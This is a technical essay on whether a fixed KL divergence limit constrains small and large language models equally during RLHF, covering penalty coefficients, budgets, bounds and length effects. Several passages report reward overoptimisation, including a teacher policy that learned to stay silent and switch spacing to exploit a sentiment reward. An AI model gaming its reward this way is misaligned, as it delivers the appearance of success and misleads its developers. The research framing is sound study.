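# Whether KL divergence measures the same degree of constraint at different model scales

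## KL budgets, penalty coefficients and the question of model size

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Developers of language models use it during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes responses and is adjusted towards those that score well. They usually limit the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen copy of the model they started from, because training for a high score for long enough can make a model produce junk. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as the most popular restraint as of 2026; many alternatives were used in one generation of models and dropped in the next.

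Suppose a lab trains two models in this way, one with 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and one with 70 billion, and uses the same KL setting for both. The larger model develops an unwanted behavior and the smaller one doesn't. The lab reports that size must be the cause, since the two models were "equally constrained". But if the setting was a penalty on KL, the two models very likely finished at different KLs. If the setting was the KL itself, they finished at the same KL, but that amount may leave one model more room to change than the other.

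In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare models from 1B to 405B parameters. They note that a fixed penalty coefficient gives a different KL at each size, which makes comparison difficult. They therefore adjusted the penalty during training to hold every model at a KL of 0.15, because they considered KL the more principled quantity to fix. This is a real improvement on fixing the penalty, but an equal KL does not by itself show that the 1B and 405B models are equally constrained.

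### Policies and rewards

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each token in turn. For any one prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses, which reinforcement learning researchers call a policy. The base policy, or reference, is the frozen starting model, usually one that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

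In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict those choices by scoring each response, then train the policy to write responses that the reward model scores highly.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model by adding to a language model an output that produces a single number, the score. They trained it so that the difference between two summaries' scores predicts which one a person will prefer. Equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means the higher-scoring summary should be preferred about 73% of the time.

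A reward model only approximates human judgement, and a policy trained against it will exploit the errors in that approximation. The proxy reward is the learned score that training maximises, and the gold reward is a more trusted score that stands in for true quality. Human judgements are the obvious gold standard but are expensive to collect, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. The stage where the gold reward falls is called overoptimisation. Stiennon and colleagues had already seen it with human judges. Light training against their reward model improved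 the summaries, but heavy training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

The main reason for restraining KL is that a reward model was trained on responses much like the base policy's, so its scores become less reliable the further the policy strays. Stiennon and colleagues give a second reason, that the restraint discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) add a third in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. For one task, they asked people to judge only the style of a passage and relied on KL to keep it coherent and on topic. A limit tight enough for one of these purposes may be too loose for another.

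### KL, nats and entropy

For a single prompt, the definition is

KL(policy ‖ base) = Σ policy(y) × ln( policy(y) / base(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses y and ln is the natural logarithm. In words, it is the average, over the trained policy's own responses, of the log ratio between the two models' probabilities.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses, A and B. The base policy gives each of them half the time. After training, the policy gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. Then

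KL = 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

KL is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. If training makes a response 2.72 times as likely, the log ratio for that response is one nat, and a thousandfold increase gives a log ratio of 6.9 nats.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the example gives 0.511, which is one reason why "KL distance", a phrase many practitioners use, is imprecise, as Lambert points out. RLHF uses the order that averages over the trained policy's responses, so a response adds a great deal if the trained policy gives it often and the base policy almost never did, but next to nothing if the trained policy has stopped giving it.

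Developers estimate KL by sampling responses from the trained policy, computing the log ratio of the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give each response, and averaging the results, because a real model has too many possible responses to sum over. The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the log ratios of its tokens. Some papers report the KL of whole responses (total KL) and others divide it by the number of tokens (per-token KL), and the two can differ by a factor of several hundred.

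Entropy is also measured in nats. The surprise of a response is the negative logarithm of its probability, so rarer responses have higher surprise. A policy's entropy is the average surprise of its own responses. The base policy above, which gives each of its two responses half the time, has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it gave A 99% of the time, its entropy would be 0.06 nats. Base entropy, the entropy of the starting model, is therefore low when that model puts most of its probability on a few responses.

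### A price or a cap

The standard training objective subtracts KL from the reward:

maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ base)

The penalty coefficient β sets how much reward is subtracted for each nat of KL divergence. With β at 0.1, a policy that moves ten nats from its base has to gain more than one unit of reward for the move to improve the objective. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that implementations often spread the penalty over the response. They subtract β times the log ratio at each token and add the reward model's score at the end.

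A lab can fix the coefficient on the KL penalty, or it can set a cap or target for the KL itself, called a KL budget. For example, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trained policies to total KL budgets of 10 and 20. A fixed coefficient does not fix the KL, so the distinction matters, although people often speak of a budget and a coefficient as if they were one setting.

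The two-response example illustrates this because the objective has an exact solution. Ziegler and colleagues show that the best policy multiplies the base probability of each response by e raised to the power (reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Let A earn a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0, and set β to 0.455. The multiplier is then about 9 for A and 1 for B, which gives the 90/10 split above and a KL of 0.37 nats. Doubling the reward for A raises its multiplier to 81, so the policy gives A nearly 99% of the time and the KL rises to 0.63 nats. The penalty per nat is still β, but the policy moves further from the base because shifting probability toward A now earns more reward.

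Actual training runs mostly stop short of the exact solution, and where they stop depends on the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model), the number of steps and chance. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KLs, which made them hard to compare. They therefore adjusted β during training. After each batch, a controller compared the measured KL with a target and raised β if the KL was too high or lowered it if too low, by at most 2% at a time. The target was 6 nats when training for vivid description and 10 when training for cheerful text. This method fixed the KL budget instead of β, and they used it within a single model size.

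The spread across sizes can be wide. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 to act as the seller in simulated negotiations. The reward was a formula for the value of the deal, not a learned reward model. All four runs used the same learning rate and a KL penalty coefficient of 0.04.

| Model size (parameters) | KL from the base at the end of training |
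|---|---|
| 2.3B | 0.0088 |
| 4.5B | 0.0157 |
| 12B | 0.022 |
| 31B | 0.0485 |

By this measure, the largest model moved five and a half times as far as the smallest, but four points are too few to establish a general law. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each size only once, and the two smaller models have a different architecture from the two larger ones. Either fact may partly explain the ordering. The looser conclusion, that the same coefficient can allow very different amounts of KL, looks safe, and another of their runs supports it. Tripling the learning rate of the 31B model, with the coefficient still at 0.04, raised its KL at step 56 from 0.027 to 0.437. A coefficient can even be too small to matter. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) set theirs at 0.001 and suspected that they could have done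 without it.

Within a single run, KL is a serviceable gauge of progress, and Bai and colleagues found that reward rises roughly in line with its square root. Gao and colleagues suggest viewing KL as "a resource to be spent", but they also explain why two policies trained to the same KL budget need not change equally. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which adds to the KL without improving anything, and a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL. They draw a firm conclusion only about comparing different training methods, for which KL is a very poor measure. But their argument does not depend on the method, and it would apply equally to two models of different sizes if one model's changes were better targeted.

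Some evidence, none of it decisive, suggests that the same KL can accompany very different outcomes in different models. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) trained three sizes of Pythia, an open model family, to summarise posts, using an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. The 2.8B model overoptimised severely at KLs similar to those that the 1B and 6.9B models reached without immediate collapse. They conclude that workable KL budgets depend on the model. Size alone does not easily explain this result, because the exception is the middle model, and they acknowledge that, with one run per setting, chance may explain part of the pattern. Tabacof and Joglekar report that their 31B seller passed all four of their preset behavioural checks at a KL of 0.437, whereas a 2.3B seller failed three at 0.313. The smaller model had trained at more than three times the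 larger one's learning rate, so size is only one possible reason for the difference.

### Two invented models

At least four things may differ between a small model and a large one and affect what a given KL means: the entropy of the base policy, the length of the responses, the tokenization (the rule by which a model cuts text into tokens) and the reward spread. Reward spread, written σ, is the standard deviation of the reward over the base policy's responses to one prompt. It is large when the reward model scores some of those responses much higher than others.

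This section uses two invented models, S (small) and L (large), to make the arithmetic concrete. Their figures are fixed, round numbers that describe each model before reinforcement learning begins.

| | S (small) | L (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward spread, σ | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Tokens per response | 200 | 300 |
| Entropy, nats per token | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Chance of solving a certain hard problem in one attempt | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 |

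Real pairs of models don't always fit this pattern. During Tabacof and Joglekar's training runs, the 31B model had an entropy of about 0.1, well below the 2.3B model's entropy of about 0.26, but the 4.5B model had the highest of the four, about 0.45.

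## Deciding what "equally constrained" means

Suppose S and L both finish training with a total KL of 8 nats. Whether that makes them equally constrained depends on what the lab wanted the limit to do, and it could have at least four things in mind:

- The chance of some particular behaviour, such as solving a hard problem or writing a threat, changed by the same amount in both models.
- Both models gained the same reward.
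- Both lost the same amount of true quality, which covers whatever the reward failed to measure, including skills they had before training.
- A person comparing the text before and after training would notice the same degree of change in both.

These yardsticks can easily disagree. For example, a model can get many more sums right with no visible change in style, or change its style completely without gaining any reward. A lab that worries about errors in its reward model should care most about true quality. A lab that blames size for an unwanted behaviour in its 70B model needs the first yardstick, because its claim is about the chance of one behaviour. Equal KL usually won't mean equal reward, because the reward gained per nat depends on the reward spread, which is larger for S than for L.

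KL comes closest to the fourth yardstick. As *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* explains, it measures how much evidence a policy's output gives, on average, that it came from that policy rather than its base. At 8 nats, one response from the trained model typically shifts the odds toward that model by a factor of about 3,000. S and L at 8 nats are therefore equally easy to tell apart from their base policies, but only for an observer who knows every probability the models assign. A slight preference for "big" over "large" throughout a long response can be strong evidence to that observer, though almost no one else would notice it.

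### A bound that holds for every model

The best argument that KL means the same thing at every size is a short piece of mathematics. Take any yes-or-no property of a response, such as "solves the problem" or "contains a threat". Let p be its probability under the base policy and q its probability after training. Now ignore everything about a response except whether it has the property. That leaves two outcomes, with a KL of

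d(q‖p) = q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This two-outcome KL can never exceed the total KL. The trained policy's probability for a response with the property is q times that response's share among all responses with the property, and the same goes for the base policy with p. The log ratio for the response is therefore ln(q/p) plus the log ratio of the two shares. Responses without the property split in the same way. Averaging over the trained policy's responses gives

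total KL = d(q‖p) + q × (KL among responses with the property) + (1 − q) × (KL among the rest)

Neither of the two added terms can be negative, because KL never is. Merging outcomes can therefore lower KL but never raise it.

The earlier example, in which training moved a policy from 50/50 to 90/10, had a KL of 0.368 nats. Suppose A was two responses, A1 and A2, with base probabilities of 25% each, and the trained policy gives them 80% and 10%. The total KL is then 0.678 nats. The shift from B to the two A's accounts for 0.368 nats, and the shift from A2 to A1 accounts for the other 0.310. That second part disappears if A1 and A2 count as one outcome.

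A policy that always shows the behaviour (q = 1) must have a total KL of at least ln(1/p). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove that only one policy achieves this minimum, the one that gives only the base policy's successful responses, in their original proportions. They also show that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward converges on the always-successful policy closest to the base in KL. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, as they acknowledge, so real training may end with a higher KL.

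The derivation doesn't involve parameters, architecture or vocabulary. If the base policy shows a behaviour once in 100 responses, making it certain requires a KL of at least 4.6 nats, whether the model has 1B or 405B parameters. The bound also holds for averages over prompts, provided that p and q are rates over the same prompts as the KL. The averaged bound doesn't apply to each prompt separately, because an average of 8 nats over 100 prompts could be 800 nats on one prompt and zero on the other 99.

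Other measures of distance don't obviously do better. Total variation distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, so a cap of 0.3 lets S and L each raise the probability of any behaviour by up to 30 percentage points, even if the base policy would never show it. A finite KL doesn't allow this because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, a response with zero probability under the base policy must keep zero probability.

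*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) compares KL with chi-squared divergence, which depends on the squares of the probability ratios instead of their logarithms. For a fixed budget, the highest probability a rare response can reach is proportional to √p under chi-squared and to 1/ln(1/p) under KL, where p is the response's base probability. With a chi-squared budget of 1, a one-in-a-million response can reach 0.1% and a one-in-a-hundred response 11%. With a KL budget of 1 nat, they can reach 10% and 36%. KL is therefore much less sensitive to differences in base probability, but it restrains rare responses only loosely. A budget of 2 nats is enough to let a one-in-a-billion response appear 11% of the time.

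### What the same budget permits S and L

The same bound applies to every model, but p differs. L's base policy solves the hard problem once in 100 attempts and S's once in a million, so raising the success rate to 1 takes 4.6 nats for L and 13.8 for S. For smaller budgets, the highest success rate each model could reach is the q at which d(q‖p) equals the budget.

| KL budget (nats) | S, at most | L, at most |
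|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 36% |
| 2 | 18% | 58% |
| 4 | 34% | 93% |
| 8 | 63% | 100% |
| 14 | 100% | 100% |

With 8 nats, L can solve the problem every time and have 3.4 nats to spare, while S can solve it at most 63% of the time. L could match that rate with only 2.2 nats. A lab that gave both models 8 nats and found that only L became reliable might have learned only that L started out better.

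*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how much KL it takes to bring a model's favourite of two options down to even odds. A 90% favourite takes 0.51 nats, and the amount rises steeply as the favourite's probability approaches 100%. It is 1.6 nats at 99%, which is L's probability of failing the hard problem, and 6.2 nats at 99.9999%, which is S's.

The comparison reverses if the lab measures changes in success rate as multiples instead of percentage points. Raising L's success rate tenfold, from 1% to 10%, requires a KL divergence of at least 0.14 nats. Raising S's tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, requires at least 0.000014 nats, about 10,000 times less. The same KL budget therefore constrains S more than L in percentage points but far less in multiples. Percentage points matter more to someone who has to deal with the resulting behaviour,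 because they show how much more often it happens, while multiples matter more to someone studying how strongly training amplifies a tendency.

The table applies to harmful behaviours too, but either model may have the higher base probability. The larger model may write working malware more often because it is more capable, or less often because its developers trained it more carefully to refuse. If L's base policy made a certain threat once in a million responses and S's once in a hundred, the two columns would swap. The same pair of models could easily have one harmful behaviour that is more likely in L and another that is more likely in S. No choice of budgets would then constrain both behaviours equally in the two models, unless the budgets were so loose that they permitted anything.

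These percentages are ceilings, and a real method may fall far below them. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) shows that this method cannot make any event more than n times as likely, and that its KL is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n when no two scores tie. With n at about 8,100, the KL limit is 8 nats. S would then solve the hard problem less than 1% of the time, even if the reward always ranked a correct answer first, because all 8,100 attempts would usually be wrong. Nearly all of the KL would come from choosing among wrong answers.

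Reinforcement learning has a related difficulty because it learns from responses the policy samples. S would need about a million attempts, on average, to produce its first correct answer, and L about a hundred. S could use up its 8 nats on other changes without ever solving the problem, so the gap between the models may be wider than the table shows. The starting point also matters in theory when the lab fixes a penalty instead of a budget. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) analyses GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. With pass/fail rewards, the success rate GRPO converges to depends on the base policy's success rate as well as on the penalty coefficient.

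One remedy is to express the budget as a fraction of ln(1/p), the divergence needed to make the behaviour certain. For the hard problem, 8 nats is 1.7 times that divergence for L and 0.58 times for S. Vijayavallabh proposes much the same remedy for systems designed to stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text, which cap the divergence between the model's output and that of a "safe" model trained without the protected works. One published setting allows 3 nats per token, or 600 nats for a 200-token response. Reproducing a typical 50-token stretch of protected text with certainty requires only about 160 nats, so the cap would not prevent it. Even a budget of half the divergence needed for certainty allows the event about half the time.

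In tests with nine different safe models, copying began when the allowance per token reached between 0.88 and 1.17 times the protected text's average surprise per token under the safe model. This range is narrow given that the safe models used six different tokenizers, which suggests that the ratio can put different models on a common scale, at least for one chosen behaviour. But these systems adjust a model's output during generation and don't train the model, so reinforcement learning may not give such consistent results.

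### KL spent on other changes

The bound is the most that one behaviour could change if all of the policy's KL came from changing that behaviour. Training also changes other things, and, as Gao and colleagues warned, the amount of KL a change adds is a poor measure of its effect.

Suppose a base policy chooses evenly between two equally good wordings at ten points in a response, and training makes it always choose the first. Each choice adds 0.69 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 6.9. The KL divergence would also be 6.9 nats if training took an insult from one in a thousand responses to every response. Readers would be far more likely to notice the insult than the fixed wordings.

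Vijayavallabh measured the KL of a system that steered a safe model towards a stronger one, token by token. On ordinary prompts, it reached 171 nats in a 200-token response, or 0.857 nats per token, regardless of how much the imitation improved the response. The minimum KL needed for a given improvement doesn't grow with length in this way, as long as the safe model sometimes produces equally good responses by itself.

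Reinforcement learning also appears to concentrate its changes in a small share of token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compares next-token probabilities before and after training on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The probabilities hardly changed at more than 80% of positions in many cases, and at more than 98% in some, although the trained models performed much better. Supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions, and less restrained forms of reinforcement learning spread their changes more widely. If a large model needs to alter fewer positions than a small one to learn the same task, an equal KL leaves the large model more room for other changes.

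A KL budget of only 10 nats can also permit an obvious change for the worse. Cohen and colleagues trained a model to play a teacher in a written conversation, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. With a budget of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment scorer rated as neutral, so the teacher reliably received half the maximum score. Most of the KL came from the first few silences. After those, the base policy also gave a high probability to silence, so continuing added very little KL. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it rated the base policy better than the 20-nat policy 89% of the time, and better than the 10-nat policy 85% of the time. The experiment used one base model, so it doesn't show how a model of another size would have behaved.

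### Forgetting at the same KL

A model trained on a new task often gets worse at things it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This forgetting is one form of lost quality, and several groups have tested whether KL predicts it.

Shenfeld and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that it does. They trained a small image classifier on a new task about 500 times with each of several methods, and measured how much it forgot of an old task. KL on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whereas the best measure of change in the network's weights accounted for 58%. In a 3B language model, KL accounted for 71%. They averaged KL over the base policy's outputs, whereas RLHF usually averages it over the trained policy's outputs, but in the classifier the usual version did almost as well, at 93%.

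They also repeated supervised fine-tuning on science questions with 3B, 7B and 14B versions of Qwen 2.5, an open model family. The larger models started with better general skills, but all three lost older skills as they gained accuracy on the new task, and the trade-off looked the same at each size. This comparison measured forgetting relative to new-task accuracy, so it doesn't settle whether the three sizes forgot equally at equal KL.

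The link is looser in Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, who trained four models of 1B to 8B parameters, from two families, on three tasks. Across models, methods and tasks, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52, which means that KL accounted for about a quarter of the variation. Some of the individual results are hard to square with any simple rule:

| Training of Llama 3.2 1B | KL (nats) | Average loss on other tasks (percentage points) |
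|---|---|---|
| Instruction following, supervised, a larger model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles, reinforcement learning | 70.6 | none (gained 0.6) |
| General knowledge, supervised, its own correct answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| General knowledge, supervised, a larger model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |

The first two runs used different prompts, and their responses may have differed greatly in length, so their KLs may not be comparable. The general-knowledge runs shared a task, and the run with the higher KL forgot less. Chen and colleagues computed KL in the same order as Shenfeld and colleagues, but estimated each value from only 100 examples, so some of the differences between runs could be noise.

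*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports similarly mixed results in a 7B and an 8B model. Higher KL correlated with more forgetting on one task, but often with less on a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so its sign is weak evidence. Still, the near-perfect relationship found in the image classifier has so far not appeared in language models.

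Size alone doesn't predict forgetting well either. *CapTrack* (2026) groups models from several families into small, medium and large, and measures a range of abilities before and after further training. For most abilities, forgetting neither rose nor fell steadily with size, though smaller models did forget more about how to cite sources. *CapTrack* doesn't match the groups on KL, so its results can't show whether a nat of KL does more damage in a small model.

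Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closer to a direct test. They used reinforcement learning to train a Mistral model and Qwen 2.5 models with 3B, 7B, 14B and 32B parameters to refuse harmful requests. They then fine-tuned each model on school mathematics problems at several learning rates, for one or two passes through the data, and plotted what remained of its safety and helpfulness scores against its per-token KL from the safety-trained version. Both scores fell as KL grew. At the same KL, the larger models kept higher safety scores, but helpfulness nearly collapsed at about 0.3 nats per token in every model.

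So a limit of 0.3 nats per token constrained all these models about equally when measured by helpfulness, but not when measured by safety. Sabbaghi and colleagues take the shared collapse as a sign that one KL range describes fine-tuning across sizes. That seems reasonable for finding the point where a model breaks, but a lab usually wants to compare models that still work. The researchers scaled helpfulness to each model's starting score but describe no such scaling for safety, so part of the larger models' safety advantage may have existed before the mathematics training. In their other mathematics runs, Mistral lost safety more sharply than Qwen, which suggests that a model's family can matter as well as its size.

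## Putting KL figures in the same unit: response length and tokenization

Sabbaghi and colleagues saw helpfulness collapse at about 0.3 nats per token, which adds up to 60 nats over one of S's 200-token responses and 90 over one of L's 300-token responses. Both totals are much larger than the 10 and 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues allowed for a whole conversation. A KL of 0.15 reported without a unit could mean 0.15 nats per response, a barely detectable change, or 0.15 nats per token, which adds up to 45 nats over one of L's responses.

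### Adding up the tokens

The log ratio for a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log ratios:

ln( policy(y) / base(y) ) = Σ ln( policy(next token | text so far) / base(next token | text so far) )

Averaging the left side over the trained policy's responses gives the total KL. For the right side, take one position and hold the text so far fixed. Averaging the log ratio over the tokens the policy might write next gives the KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that point. Averaging again over the texts the policy actually produces, and adding up the positions, gives

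total KL = expected sum of the next-token KLs along the trained policy's own responses

This is the chain rule for KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) writes it in this form for responses of any length.

Take a response of two tokens. The base policy gives A and B even odds as the first token, and C and D even odds as the second. After training, the policy writes A 90% of the time and always follows it with C, but the odds after B are still even. The first choice has a KL of 0.368 nats. The second has a KL of 0.693 nats after A and zero after B, so

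total KL = 0.368 + 0.9 × 0.693 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.992 nats.

The weights of 0.9 and 0.1 come from the trained policy. A lab that measured the same next-token KLs on text from the base policy would weight them equally and get 0.715.

The decision to stop is also a token, so *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) includes an end-of-text symbol in the sum. A lab that leaves it out misses part of the KL of a policy that has learned to stop earlier. The paper also uses the chain rule to make KL estimates less noisy. Sampled log ratios vary so much that their average can be negative, which a true KL never is. At each position, the paper's method replaces the sampled log ratio with the exact next-token KL, summed over the whole vocabulary. The expected value stays the same and the variance can't increase. In tests on GPT-2, a small early language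 model, the variance fell substantially.

If S and L both finish with a total KL of 8 nats, S averages 0.040 nats per token and L averages 0.027, so the per-token figures alone would make L look more tightly constrained. If the lab instead holds both at 0.040 nats per token, S gets 8 nats per response and L gets 12. For a behaviour that both base policies show once in a million responses, the extra 4 nats raise the maximum possible rate from 63% to 89%.

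Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which widens the gap between per-token and total KL. At 0.040 nats per token, a trace of 10,000 tokens has a total KL of 400 nats, far more than is needed to make a one-in-a-million behaviour certain. A total of 8 nats over the same trace is 0.0008 nats per token, which is easy to mistake for no change.

### A longer conversation at the same total

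The best evidence for measuring KL as a total comes from the teacher that learned to fall silent in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Mixtral, an open model, generated the student's lines and was the teacher's base policy. For the teacher's lines, a small network took Mixtral's activations as input and adjusted Mixtral's next-token probabilities. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues first tried the usual constant penalty per token, but couldn't find a value that worked. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the teacher from learning anything. They therefore built the budget into the network, which set at each token what fraction of the remaining nats to use. The budget rose from zero to its final 10 or 20 nats over the first half of training.

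Besides falling silent, the 20-nat teacher switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more student replies, and so more rewards, into 256 tokens. As with silence, nearly all of the KL from this change came at the moment of switching. Ten nats were too few for the teacher to adopt the new spacing or make silence certain, but it still used almost all of them to make silence more likely.

Cohen and colleagues then trained the policies further on conversations of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. This halved the KL per token, but empty turns made up about the same share of the teacher's turns as before at 10 nats, and a larger share at 20 nats. The 20-nat policy in a long conversation had the same KL per token as the 10-nat policy in a short one, about 0.04 nats per token of transcript, but it produced empty turns more often. They conclude that developers should think in terms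 of total KL.

That advice suits a change like silence, which adds very little KL once it has started, but it suits a repeated change less well. A policy that favours "big" over "large" adds KL each time it chooses between them, so spreading 8 nats over twice as much text would leave each choice less biased. A lab can tell which kind of change it has by plotting the KL accumulated up to each position in the response. For silence, the curve rises steeply and then flattens, whereas for word choice it keeps climbing. The experiment used one base model and one reward, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. It shows that a longer text doesn't always dilute a change, but not how often this happens.

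A total also doesn't show where in the response the change occurred. By the chain rule, a policy can copy its base for thousands of tokens and still have its whole KL budget left, as Cohen and colleagues point out. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) gives a reason to expect the change to be concentrated in the answer when the reward depends only on the final answer. It analyses training that rewards a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. Changing the answer adds KL at only a few tokens, whereas changing the reasoning adds it at every altered token. The way to reach agreement that adds the least KL is therefore to leave the reasoning alone and push every attempt towards the same answer. This is an argument about incentives, and a real training run may not reach that solution.

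Per-token averages don't show this kind of concentration. Suppose S's 8 nats all fell on 2% of its 200 tokens, about the share that changed in the sparsest case in *Sparse but Critical*. Four tokens would then have 2 nats each, and the average would still be 0.040.

### When a per-token figure helps

Total KL generally grows with the length of the text, as *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) notes, so totals from experiments on different texts aren't directly comparable. If one lab tests its policy on one-paragraph summaries and another on long essays, the second will probably report a higher total even if both policies differ from their base models by the same amount in a typical sentence. Per-token KL is also easier to follow during training, because the total can rise as responses get longer even if the policy is no further from its base model at any point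 in the text.

Per-token KL is flawed as a constraint, though, because a policy can lower it by adding words that the base policy would have written anyway. Padding one of S's 8-nat responses from 200 to 400 tokens lowers the per-token KL from 0.040 to 0.020 without bringing the policy any closer to the base. Per-token KL also depends on base entropy, because a token to which the base policy already gave high probability has less room to change.

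"Per token" can also mean two different calculations. Suppose a batch contains one response of 100 tokens and another of 900, each with a total log ratio of 9 nats. Dividing all 18 nats by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.018. Averaging within each response first gives 0.09 and 0.01, which average to 0.05. One lab could therefore report nearly three times the KL that another reports for the same two responses.

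### Length differs between sizes, in both directions

The choice of unit matters mainly because small and large models often write responses of different lengths. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) lists how many tokens models of different sizes in Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 family wrote on the same set of tests. *SchemaGUI* (2026) measured the length of responses to requests for user interfaces, and *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs* (2026) measured the length of responses to requests for netlists, which list a circuit's components and the connections between them.

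| Source and family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, Qwen3.5 | 9B: 260 million tokens in all | 27B: 98 million tokens in all |
| *SchemaGUI*, Qwen3.5 without reasoning, in English | 4B: 702 tokens | 27B: 361 tokens |
| *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs*, Gemma 3 | 12B: 1,577 characters | 27B: 1,216 characters |
| *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs*, Qwen3.5, reasoning only | 9B: 5,402 characters | 27B: 21,826 characters |

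In most of these pairs the smaller model writes more, which is the opposite of S and L. *MiCoTA* (2025) found the same tendency in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters, and suggests that small models may need more words to cover every step. But the 27B Qwen3.5 model wrote four times as much reasoning as the 9B model on the netlist task, although it used far fewer tokens on the test suite. A lab therefore can't base a length correction on size alone, and has to measure both models on the prompts it cares about.

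Settings can affect response length more than model size does. In *SchemaGUI*, turning on reasoning increased the 4B model's response length from 702 tokens to 4,992. Length also varies within one model. The 9B model's reasoning on the netlist task ranged from about 1,200 characters to almost 60,000, so a single average leaves out much of the variation.

Reinforcement learning changes response lengths again. *RAST* (2025) reports that models trained this way generally wrote longer answers to mathematics problems than their base models. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which trained a trillion-parameter model, found that responses kept getting longer even on easy questions the model already answered correctly on the first attempt. Doubling the maximum length from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens nearly doubled the average length but increased the reward only slightly.

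Because of this growth, a fixed per-token KL target allows a rising total KL per response. If S's responses grow from 200 to 400 tokens while a controller holds KL at 0.040 nats per token, its total rises from 8 nats to 16. If L's responses stay at 300 tokens at the same per-token KL, its total stays at 12 nats, so S is allowed less total divergence than L at the start of the run and more at the end.

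### What the coefficient multiplies

The standard objective subtracts β times total KL from the reward, so the penalty per nat is β whatever the length of the response. If the code subtracts β times the per-token KL instead, the penalty per nat shrinks as the response gets longer. With β at 0.1, it is 0.0005 for S and about 0.00033 for L, so L is penalized a third less for the same total KL. For a 10,000-token trace it is 0.00001, and a coefficient that worked well on short answers has almost no effect.

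The original version of GRPO averages both the reward term and the KL penalty over the tokens in each response, then over responses. Dividing by length therefore weakens both together, and if every response has the same length, the balance between them is still reward minus β times total KL. The averaging makes the KL term easy to misread as a per-token penalty. A lab that copies the averaged KL and subtracts it from an undivided reward weakens the penalty by a factor of several hundred.

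When response lengths vary, the averaging method also determines which responses influence the penalty most. In the batch with 100 and 900 tokens, the short response accounts for 90% of the penalty if the code averages within responses first, but only half if it pools all the tokens. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of reinforcement learning techniques, explains that DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, pools them. The same β restrains changes in long responses more under pooling.

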